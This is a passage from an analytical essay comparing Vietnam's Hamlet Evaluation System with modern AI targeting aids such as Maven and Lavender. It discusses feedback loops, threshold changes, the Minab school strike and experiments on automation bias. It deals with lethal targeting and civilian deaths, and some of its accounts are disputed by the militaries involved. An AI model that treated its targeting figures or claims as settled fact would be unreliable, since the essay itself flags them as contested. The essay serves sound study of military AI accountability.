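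The theory only partly fits the HES. CORDS never retrained the system on outcomes, and the stored probabilities stayed the same even when analysts rearranged the scores in 1971. Feedback came through the hamlets' conditions, which a fixed rule graded again each quarter. Rounding made the response abrupt for a single hamlet, since a change of 0.01 could double its risk. The response was smoother across thousands of hamlets, because a small shift in a cut-off would have changed the grades of only a few.

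### Records that confirm themselves

In predictive policing, software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues modeled this process as drawing balls from an urn. Each color stands for a district, the color drawn determines where the police go, and any crime they discover there adds another ball of that color. If one district has even slightly more crime, the police eventually spend nearly all their time in it. If the districts have equal crime, chance differences in the early draws can leave a lasting imbalance in patrols.

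The effect happens faster if police always go to the district with more recorded crimes. Suppose two districts have the same crime rate but start with 60 and 40 recorded crimes. The next 100 crimes recorded all come from the first district, which then has 160 of the 200 records, or 80 percent.

This runaway effect happens only when new records come mainly from places where the police have already decided to look. Crime reports from residents weaken the effect but don't remove it. Ensign and colleagues propose counting discoveries from heavily patrolled districts less often, to offset the extra attention they get.

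The HES did not have this fault in the same form, because advisers were supposed to report on every hamlet whether or not aircraft had struck it. The national list of Viet Cong suspects was closer to the policing case, since it recorded people who had already come to the authorities' attention. Correcting the HES data would not have stopped the feedback loop in Vietnam, because the bombing could make the hamlets themselves worse even when the scores were accurate, whereas in policing the record can become wrong without any change in the districts.

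### When people aim at the measure

Discussing British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when officials use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and most have a clear parallel in pacification.

Choosing cases by their scores also selects for errors. If officials pick hamlets for a campaign because of their low grades, some may appear to improve the next month only because their first grades were too low by mistake. Officials may also change something that accompanies success without causing it. The CIA's original checklist asked whether local officials dared to sleep in the hamlet, and a government that ordered them to stay would have raised the grade without making anyone safer. A pattern that holds in ordinary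 conditions may fail at the extremes. Finally, other people may adapt to the scores for their own reasons. Viet Cong who knew about the grades could have kept a hamlet quiet to avoid bombing.

The law applies only when there is a gap between the measure and the goal, and pressure to improve the measure. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang proved in 2024 that the outcome depends critically on the size of the rare, large gaps. If very large gaps are common enough, pushing the measure higher can harm the goal, not just stop helping it.

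Goodhart's law explains the doubtful claims of progress in Vietnam better than it explains the bombing. Advisers knew that their superiors wanted higher grades, but they couldn't see how close a hamlet was to a cut-off. If a good report on schools and markets kept aircraft away under the redesigned tables, a district chief who found this out would have had a strong new reason to write one, whether or not it was true.

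### Danger and the effect of a strike

The HES had three faults as a guide to bombing. Its grades were coarse, strikes could affect later scores, and it measured danger rather than the likely effect of a strike, which planners needed to know. Fixing one fault would not have fixed the others. For example, reporting 4.49 instead of a B would have removed the jump at the cut-off between grades, but commanders with sorties to use could still have sent them to the places with the lowest scores.

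Consider three hamlets, again with invented numbers:

| Hamlet | Chance of an active guerrilla squad without a strike | With a strike | Effect of the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 75% | +5 points |
| Second | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| Third | 50% | 35% | −15 points |

An accurate danger score puts the first hamlet at the top of the target list, although bombing it makes matters slightly worse. A strike reduces guerrilla activity only in the third hamlet, and even there a planner would have to weigh that reduction against the people the strike would kill. Making the danger scores in the first column more accurate would not reveal the effects of bombing in the last column.

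This was probably the most serious of the three faults. Most of the rise in bombing from the safest grade to the least safe came within grades, where rounding played no part. If that bombing had effects like the ones Dell and Querubin measured at the cut-offs, finer grades would have directed aircraft more consistently to places where bombing backfired. That is a large assumption, because their estimates cover only strikes that depended on a grade.

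Estimating the effect of a strike is much harder than estimating danger, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a bombed hamlet if it had not been bombed. Planners would have needed to compare similar hamlets, some bombed and some not. Dell and Querubin call an unrestricted random allocation of bombing unfeasible and unethical. But commanders could have canceled a random tenth of the strikes that were planned without fresh intelligence, kept those aircraft on the ground, and compared the spared hamlets a few months later with those where the strikes went ahead.

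## Reports on AI decision support in recent wars

Researchers can study the HES in detail because its data tapes, manuals and designers' memos survived and became public. The systems that now help armies choose targets are largely secret. Officials describe the Maven Smart System, the main American one, mostly to praise it. Anonymous officers supplied most of the public account of two Israeli systems, the Gospel and Lavender, and the Israeli military disputes what they said. The Pentagon has investigated the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but by 26 November 2026 it had not released its findings.

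### Maven, from drone footage to Iran

Maven began as a project to make software recognize objects in drone video. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, that Google was the Pentagon's first technology partner and left in 2018 after protests over its involvement in targeting. The software company Palantir replaced it and built the Maven Smart System, which combines the object-recognition results with other intelligence in a single display.

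*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains what such a system does. The system takes in sensor data, imagery, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly units, connects them, and tailors the result to each user. An officer in charge of artillery might see likely threats, their priority and the units best placed to attack them. Once a human approves, Maven sends the target and the firing order to the artillery.

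The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested Maven in August 2020, with results that were not especially good. By 2022, according to the brief, 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. This figure, the best known in Maven's favor, measures how many staff the work needed, not how often they chose the right target. In an earlier study, from 2024, Probasco reported that the corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

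Maven had 20,000 active users in 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September it had more than 100,000, a senior Pentagon official told a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was Maven's largest test. O'Connor (2026) recounts in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, wrote that humans would always decide what to shoot,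 but that AI could reduce hours or days of work to seconds.

These officials are good sources for how many targets the military struck, but they haven't explained how much Maven contributed to each strike. Reports also differ on how the military used Claude, Anthropic's language model, with Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helped Maven identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The disagreement may be partly over wording, since a "point of interest" becomes a target when an officer approves it. According to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026), the government also acknowledged in a lawsuit that it had used Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, for strikes on Iran.

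### The Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military has said that it uses software to produce targets. Aviv Kochavi, its former chief of staff, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that Israel used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that during the war of May 2021 a machine had produced 100 a day. In November 2023 the military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of its new war in Gaza, or about 430 a day. The Gospel, a system the military has named publicly, recommends buildings and other structures to analysts as targets.

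Lavender reportedly rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described the software in +972 Magazine in April 2024, after interviewing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, it learned patterns in known militants' data and then searched for similar patterns among Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Early in the war, they said, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

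Someone had to set the rating at which a person became a target. The officers said that this threshold kept changing, and one recalled that on days with too few targets they attacked people with lower ratings. The possible effect of such a change can be illustrated with invented numbers for a territory with 500,000 men, of whom 30,000 are fighters.

| Threshold | Fighters marked | Other men marked | Share of marked men who are not fighters |
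|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18,000 | 2,350 | 12% |
| Lower | 24,000 | 9,400 | 28% |
| Added by lowering it | 6,000 | 7,050 | 54% |

Under the lower threshold, about a quarter of the men on the list are not fighters, including more than half of those newly added. An accuracy check made before the change would provide no information about the added men.

The officers said that in one such check, about two weeks into the war, staff examined a random sample of several hundred people marked by Lavender and judged 90 percent of the identifications correct. The army then let officers use the lists widely. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The true number could be higher, because the staff could only compare Lavender's results with other intelligence, which might also have been wrong. One officer said the training data had included employees of the Hamas-run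 internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A model trained on such labels would tend to mark similar civil servants, and a reviewer who used the same labels would judge those results correct.

Officers then spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so any woman on the list was there by mistake. The check could not identify men who were listed by mistake. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days.

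The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and that it often struck these men at home. If the army wrongly identified a man as a militant, a strike could therefore kill him and his whole family.

The Israeli military rejected this account in April 2024. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

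The two sides agree that a database existed and that humans were involved, but they disagree about whether it rated people and how carefully anyone checked the results. The six officers' accounts are serious evidence because they are detailed and broadly consistent, and particularly because some of the officers had taken part in the conduct they described. But neither Abraham nor the military has released ratings or internal test results, so outsiders can't confirm the 10 percent error rate or the 20 seconds. The military says its rules require independent checks, but that doesn't show how long those checks took.

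### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the country's south. O'Connor writes that 156 civilians were killed, 120 of them children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

The school in Minab stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, and US databases still listed it as a military site. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, summarizes a Bloomberg investigation based on officials who knew the Pentagon's findings. Walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the military area years earlier. The Chinese news site Ifeng, in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), cited American media reports that commercial satellite images from 2018 showed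 brightly colored walls and a soccer field. It also reported that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database.

The record was wrong about one building among several. Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that the same block contained buildings used by the Guard Corps navy, which were lawful targets. The New York Times also reported that Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which may explain why nobody had reviewed the entry more carefully.

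Anonymous officials' accounts of the warnings are hard to reconcile. Three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets contained repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Ifeng reports that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in a different program, or if they showed only that an entry was old, not that the site had changed. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

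It is also unclear whether AI helped put the school on the day's target list. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who blame human-maintained data. It points out that reviewers had little reason to doubt that the site was military if they relied on the old record and did not compare new satellite photos with earlier ones. However, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not independently select targets. If planners had listed the site before the war, the software may only have carried an old mistake forward faster. To determine this, an investigator would need to know when the site entered the list, whether any model raised its priority, and what the last reviewer saw.

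Little official information about the strike is available. In March a preliminary investigation found that the United States was at fault. An American official and another person familiar with the targeting confirmed to the Washington Post (2026) that the military appeared to have carried out the strike. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent blamed the later delay on the need to look further into failures that went back years. In early July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings that month.

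Admiral Cooper came closest to a public admission when he testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The UN mission said there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, but that finding is separate from any about the software.

Central Command has changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still can't correct the military's official databases.

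### The three systems side by side

| | HES | Maven | Lavender, as its users described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assesses | Hamlets | Mainly objects and sites | People |
| Source of the data | Advisers' answers to fixed questions | Sensors, imagery and intelligence records | Surveillance data |
| Method | Fixed probabilities and tables | Learned models, databases and human-made lists | A learned model |
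| Score or cut-off | Grades A to E, with cut-offs set by the designers | No public details | Rating from 1 to 100, with a threshold officers changed |
| What the user sees | A letter | Sites and options on a screen | A marked name |
| Pace | New grades each month or quarter | About 340 targets struck a day in Iran | About 20 seconds per person |

Modern sensors are much faster than a district adviser who had a month to visit 37 hamlets, but Minab shows that only some of the data are new. A drone can locate a building within seconds. Identifying it as a barracks or a school may depend on a record written years earlier, and in Minab that record had been out of date for at least seven years. The HES's preprinted quarterly forms had a similar fault on a smaller scale, though advisers were supposed to review the old answers every three months.

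In both systems, people also recorded useful information where planners would not see it. HES advisers wrote comments on the back of the original worksheet, but these did not affect the grade. The analyst who noticed the changes in Minab recorded them in a system that did not update the target's official entry. A better formula would not have helped in either case, because the information was never entered into it.

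The systems differ more in their cut-offs. HES planners couldn't change the boundary between a B and a C, and few of them could have known exactly where it was. If the officers' account of Lavender is right, the people who needed targets could lower the threshold until they had enough. That would put people at risk because a commander wanted more strikes, rather than by accident, as happened to some hamlets through the HES's arbitrary rounding. Maven must have cut-offs too, since object-detection software needs a confidence level at which to report an object, but the military hasn't published them or said who sets them.

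All three wars involved pressure to use available aircraft and bombs. Commanders in Vietnam had weekly quotas of flights to use. One of Abraham's sources recalled superiors shouting for more targets after the first ones had run out. In July 2026 Cooper told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. Running out of targets is one of the few natural limits on a bombing campaign, and a system that can always supply another name or building removes it.

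Showing users more information is only a partial solution. The HES printout didn't show planners when an answer was old or a grade was borderline. If CNN's sources are right, the American platform did display warnings about old intelligence, and people under pressure ignored them. Experiments can test how users respond to such advice by varying the warning and the time allowed.

Human review was sometimes this fast before AI. The analysts in Saigon who checked each month's HES forms had about 31 seconds per form, assuming an eight-hour day, not much more than the 20 seconds reportedly spent on each Lavender target. But the analysts were only checking paperwork. The bombing came later and went through other people, who could use weeks of other intelligence. In Gaza, the short check was reportedly the main obstacle between the list and the strike.

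The rest of the American process is slower. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that the military still plans most air strikes on a 72-hour cycle, a timetable first set during the Vietnam War. About 24 of those hours go into developing and ranking targets, which staff have done with spreadsheets and slides. The two researchers want AI to shorten the cycle so that commanders can bring forward dozens of targets at short notice. A shorter cycle would make air power more responsive, but it would also leave less time to notice mistakes.

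### What happens after a strike

In the American air planning cycle, planners also use pilots' mission reports and damage assessments from earlier strikes to select the next targets. These reports can show that a bomb destroyed a building, but not whether the building was worth destroying. A closer parallel to Vietnam would be a strike that changes the behavior software uses to infer danger.

Abraham's article points to one way a feedback loop could arise. It quotes a book by an Israeli intelligence commander that describes a machine much like Lavender, in which frequent changes of phone or address count as signs of militancy. Bombing forces civilians to change both. If Lavender used such signs, the strikes could have raised the ratings of people who were merely fleeing. Nobody has shown that this occurred, and the military could have corrected for it. The evidence for a feedback loop in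 Vietnam is much stronger.

Advisers kept reporting to the HES on hamlets after aircraft had bombed them, which let Dell and Querubin measure the damage decades afterward. The system's successors may lack this advantage, since a person marked by Lavender could not appear in a later report if the strike killed him. If the army then counted a dead man as a militant because Lavender had marked him, the strike would seem to confirm the rating, much as Phoenix Program files sometimes listed a man as Viet Cong only after his death.

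Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine makes the decision matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues that leaders in the Iran war confused the speed and number of strikes with success. American officers in Vietnam similarly mistook the body count for success.

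Few writers on the new systems discuss Vietnam in detail. O'Connor lists it among wars in which the United States had overwhelming firepower and advanced technology but shifting goals. Belcher makes the most direct comparison, calling the HES a precursor of "big data" analytics. His comparison holds better for the commander's view than for the technology. The HES used fixed tables, whereas a learned model finds patterns in examples, so even the model's makers may struggle to explain why it marked one building and not another. A learned model can also be far more accurate than a fixed table if people have labeled the examples correctly.

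### Could AI reduce civilian harm?

American forces killed civilians because of bad information long before they had Maven. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and of a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Software could help prevent such errors by comparing new and old satellite images, searching public sources for schools and clinics, or linking an analyst's note to the target it concerns. Any of these might have saved the children in Minab. The two researchers also expect a single shared database to remove the discrepancies between commands' target lists that can lead to civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops.

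Lewis thinks this is possible but rarely happens, because militaries seldom ask for such features. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that only copies existing tasks can make that kind of error faster. The changes to Maven since Minab partly address this problem, and they confirm that the military could have asked for more of these checks before the war.

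The argument against relies partly on Maven's history. The software came into use in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson that Shabibi cites. In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two of the three men inside. The survivor, who lost an arm, said he and his friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

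If Manson's account is right, the system correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander also needed to know who was in it and whether they posed a threat. Better object recognition would not have provided that information. Similarly, an accurate E rating for a hamlet did not by itself justify bombing it.

Maven's object recognition was unreliable at first. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. AI has improved so much since then that these figures are a poor guide to the 2026 version, but they are still relevant to strikes in earlier years.

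Shabibi argues that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there, and that there is no evidence Maven made targeting more accurate. The second claim is stronger, because the first compares the years before and after Maven, and other things changed as well. In 2017 President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia, and the number of strikes increased. To separate Maven's effect from that of the looser rules, researchers would need to compare similar strikes made with and without Maven, but the number of strikes that used it is classified.

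Greater accuracy might not reduce the number of deaths. Suppose a military makes 1,000 strikes and 2 percent of them, or 20, hit the wrong target. If AI halves the error rate but enables the military to make 5,000 strikes, 50 hit the wrong target. Defenders of AI usually compare the risk per strike, while critics compare the total number of errors. Both comparisons can be correct, and which one matters more depends on whether the military would have made the additional strikes anyway.

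### American rules on testing and records

The January 2023 version of the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires rigorous checks of hardware and software and realistic operational tests. It covers weapons that can select or attack targets with some autonomy. It largely does not cover programs that recommend targets to a human, although the human may have only seconds to disagree.

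The department's AI principles, adopted in 2020, apply more widely. They require AI to be "reliable", with testing throughout its life, and "traceable", with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit. They set no maximum error rate and do not specify what a unit must save after each strike. The Pentagon may have stricter classified rules for Maven.

In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of the fiscal year, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, Brian Hudson objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public accounting after a strike causes grave harm to civilians. The long delay over Minab supports at least his point about public accounting.

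There is also direct evidence of poor record keeping. In March a military spokesperson told reporters that the United States had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular air strikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). The spokesperson may have meant only that nobody could search the records easily. But if the statement is literally true, the military can't tell whether strikes that used AI killed more or fewer civilians than others, and nobody can properly test the military's confidence in Maven or critics' distrust of it.

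For a study of AI targeting modeled on Dell and Querubin's, the military would have to keep several records for each candidate target, including those that commanders rejected: the data as they stood that day, the model version, its exact score, any threshold in force, and what the reviewer saw and for how long. Researchers could recalculate the HES scores because the stored probabilities never changed. If developers retrain or replace a model every few months, researchers could recalculate its past scores only if the military had saved each version.

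## Experiments on people who receive a machine's advice

The jumps in bombing at the cut-offs show that HES grades changed planners' decisions in Vietnam, but not whether planners weighed the grades against other reports or simply accepted them. Researchers have since studied how battle managers, cadets and judges respond to a machine's advice, looking for two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice over other evidence, even when the advice is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right.

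### The Air Force's exercises

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of two-week exercises in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software developers build AI tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and the battle managers try the tools in simulated combat.

In DASH 2, in July 2025, crews had to choose the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Seven teams of developers watched crews do this without help and then built tools for them. The Department of War, as the Defense Department is now called, published the official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). It describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and credits the machines with 30 times as many options as crews working alone. Two companies'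 tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs the exercises, was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said that some of the machine's options were not viable. For example, a tool might suggest a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy skies. He concluded that a human would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

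A reviewer could not check them all at that speed, because 6,000 solutions in one hour leaves 0.6 seconds for each. In practice a crew needs only one or two good options per problem, so most of the 300 or so can go unread. But then another cut-off rule has to determine which ones reach the crew.

In September 2025, DASH 3 gave the tools the harder problem of planning whole courses of action, with routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft, for American, Canadian and British operators. The table's figures for DASH 2 come from General Claude, and those for DASH 3 come from Henley (2026), *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

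| | People alone | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2: time to produce options | 16 minutes for 3 | 8 seconds for 10 |
| DASH 3: time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| DASH 3: share that were viable | 48% | 97% for the best tools |

The gain in speed is far too large to be due to chance. The last row is weaker evidence, because it compares the best tools with people's typical performance. The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so the organizers added effects such as airfield closures by hand. This made DASH 3 a limited test of the kind of mistake General Claude had described.

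Operators trusted the tools more as the exercise went on. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was skeptical at first, came to regard some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave crews a good start. More trust is good if the tool deserves it, but it doesn't show that operators would notice a bad option. To test that, the organizers would have to plant some bad options and count how many the crews rejected. The official accounts of DASH 2 and DASH 3 don't include such a count.

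In a May 2026 exercise, the Air Force linked three tools, so that one identified objects, the next matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and the last proposed courses of action. With the tools, one captain's team finished five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour it had needed for a single task a week earlier, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). But when tools are linked, a mistake by one can carry through to the next. If each of three tools were right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73 percent of the time. In a separate exercise in June 2025, software from the Maven system recommended targets to targeting teams. The Air Force found human judgment "complementary" to the machine's, Fletcher reports, but gave no figures.

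The exercises have the right participants doing work close to real targeting, but while they provide good evidence about speed, their evidence about human review is weak. This gap is common in military testing. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) write in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that many systems rely on a human to fix the machine's errors, but testers generally don't check this assumption effectively. Testers also often overlook that the human may reject a correct choice. An algorithm can run through huge numbers of test cases, while a test with people may have only tens of participants.

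Helmer and colleagues warn that a system with a 95 percent reliable algorithm can be worse overall than one with a 90 percent reliable algorithm. Suppose each system makes 1,000 recommendations. The first makes 50 errors, and if its users catch 10 percent of them, 45 remain. The second makes 100 errors, but if a clearer display lets users catch 70 percent of them, 30 remain.

### Cadets and the enemy aircraft

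A survey experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point counted both kinds of mistake. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) showed 236 cadets pictures of aircraft and asked whether each belonged to their own military or the enemy's. The cadets had to judge from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with some features hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each round.

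In most rounds the cadets gave a first answer, received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then keep their answer or change it. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in an earlier survey by Horowitz and Kahn. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

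In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in about 8 percent of the cases where it was wrong. The public did so in about 18 percent. (The paper's lower figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all the easier AI rounds, including those where the advice was right.)

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may have protected the cadets, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap in how the groups responded to advice remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public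 survey also dates from 2022, and young people's experience of AI changed a great deal in the next three years.

Ignoring good advice was the more common mistake among cadets, although the published figure needs care. The researchers count 229 of the cadets' 516 easier AI rounds, or 44 percent, as rejections of correct advice. That figure seems to include cadets who had been right from the start and merely kept their answer. A rough correction is possible if we assume that the advice was right in half the rounds and that cadets' first answers were as good as in practice:

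| Cadet's first answer | AI's advice | Rounds | Cadet switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | About 199 | 20 (10%) |
| Wrong | Right | About 59 | 29 (49%) |

On these assumptions, cadets gave up a right answer only a tenth of the time, but they kept a wrong answer about half the time even after the AI gave them the right one. If the time limit made their first answers worse than in practice, they kept an even larger share of their mistakes.

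Such stubbornness can be deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The cadets will become officers, but they risked nothing in this study. Each made only ten decisions and received a tiny amount of course credit for taking part. The task also differed from targeting because a cadet could compare a wing with a guide, whereas a planner in Saigon had nothing similar to compare with a hamlet's C rating. The harder rounds, in which one feature was completely hidden and nobody could verify the advice, come closest to the planner's position, but Kahn and colleagues left them out of their analysis of the two mistakes.

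### Stated confidence and limited time

The experiment also varied how the advice was presented. Some participants read that the AI or analyst had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task, and others that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds with the well-tested adviser and 4.6 percent with the other. For the public the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent, practically the same. (The paper's summary tables give higher overall rates of switching, so the contrast between the two groups is more informative than the percentages themselves.)

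Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. The response was reasonable, since good testing is a reason to trust a tool. But the advice was right or wrong at random whatever the description, so the machine described as "well-tested" was no more accurate than the other. The cadets were responding to a label, which helps only if it is true. The confidence rating that human advisers gave in the original HES was a label of this kind, and most of them saw little value in it.

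Making a tool more accurate can also make people worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people missed more of a machine's errors when it was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A targeting officer who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations in a row may be poorly prepared for the next wrong one. An experiment with ten rounds of advice that is wrong half the time can't reproduce that situation.

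The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of haste, because the researchers made rounds harder both by limiting time and by hiding features. Comparing easy and hard rounds therefore measures the combined effect. The experiment allowed 7 to 10 seconds, less than the disputed 20 seconds per person that Israeli officers described in Gaza. A cleaner test would give all reviewers the same cases and scores, but give some 20 seconds and others five minutes.

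### Judges in Dane County

Judges who set bail are closer to a targeting staff in some respects. They are experienced officials who decide real cases one after another, usually within minutes, and their mistakes can do serious harm. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomized trial of a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

The assessment uses a person's age, current charge and criminal record. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new crime, another for the risk of missing a court date, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A fixed set of rules then turns these into a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", which is release without payment. The method resembles the HES decision tables, except that the weights behind the scores came from past cases instead of officers' estimates.

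Clerks calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit, as *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains. The two groups of cases should therefore have been alike in everything but the printout. The final results are in Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. For people with a score of 5 for new crime, the judges decided as follows:

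| | Signature bond | Cash bail of $500 or less | Higher cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge saw the printout | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Judge did not see it | 58% | 19% | 23% |

The score changed judges' decisions but had no significant effect on what happened afterward. Police arrested 28 percent of people for a new crime when the judge had seen the printout and 27 percent when the judge had not. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness also did not differ significantly.

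Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations: the score was poor at separating risky people from safe ones, and bail itself made little difference. They estimate that bail would have changed the behavior of only about 5 percent of those arrested. The problem is the same as with ranking hamlets by danger, because even a judge who knew exactly who would miss court wouldn't have known whose behavior bail would change.

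*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,891 first arrests from the trial. Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30 percent of cases when they had not seen it and in 24 percent when they had. Most of the agreement therefore came from judges who would have made the same decision anyway, not from deference. Similarly, if an army reports that its officers accept a high share of a machine's suggestions, the officers might be accepting them blindly, or they might have had the same information as the machine.

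Seeing the recommendation did not help the judges in this court decide more accurately or choose better which recommendations to overrule. Their decisions were still better than the recommendations alone, which were harsher. Following them every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail.

Some of this may not apply to targeting. A judge hears from a defense lawyer, but nobody spoke for the residents of a hamlet when planners chose targets. A court can also reverse a bail decision. The trial may have missed some of the score's influence because it randomized cases rather than judges. A judge who learned from the printouts which facts the formula emphasized could have focused on the same facts in hearings without a printout. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the county's data to simulate how judges' biases could alter the trial's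 estimates.

### When officials overrule the machine

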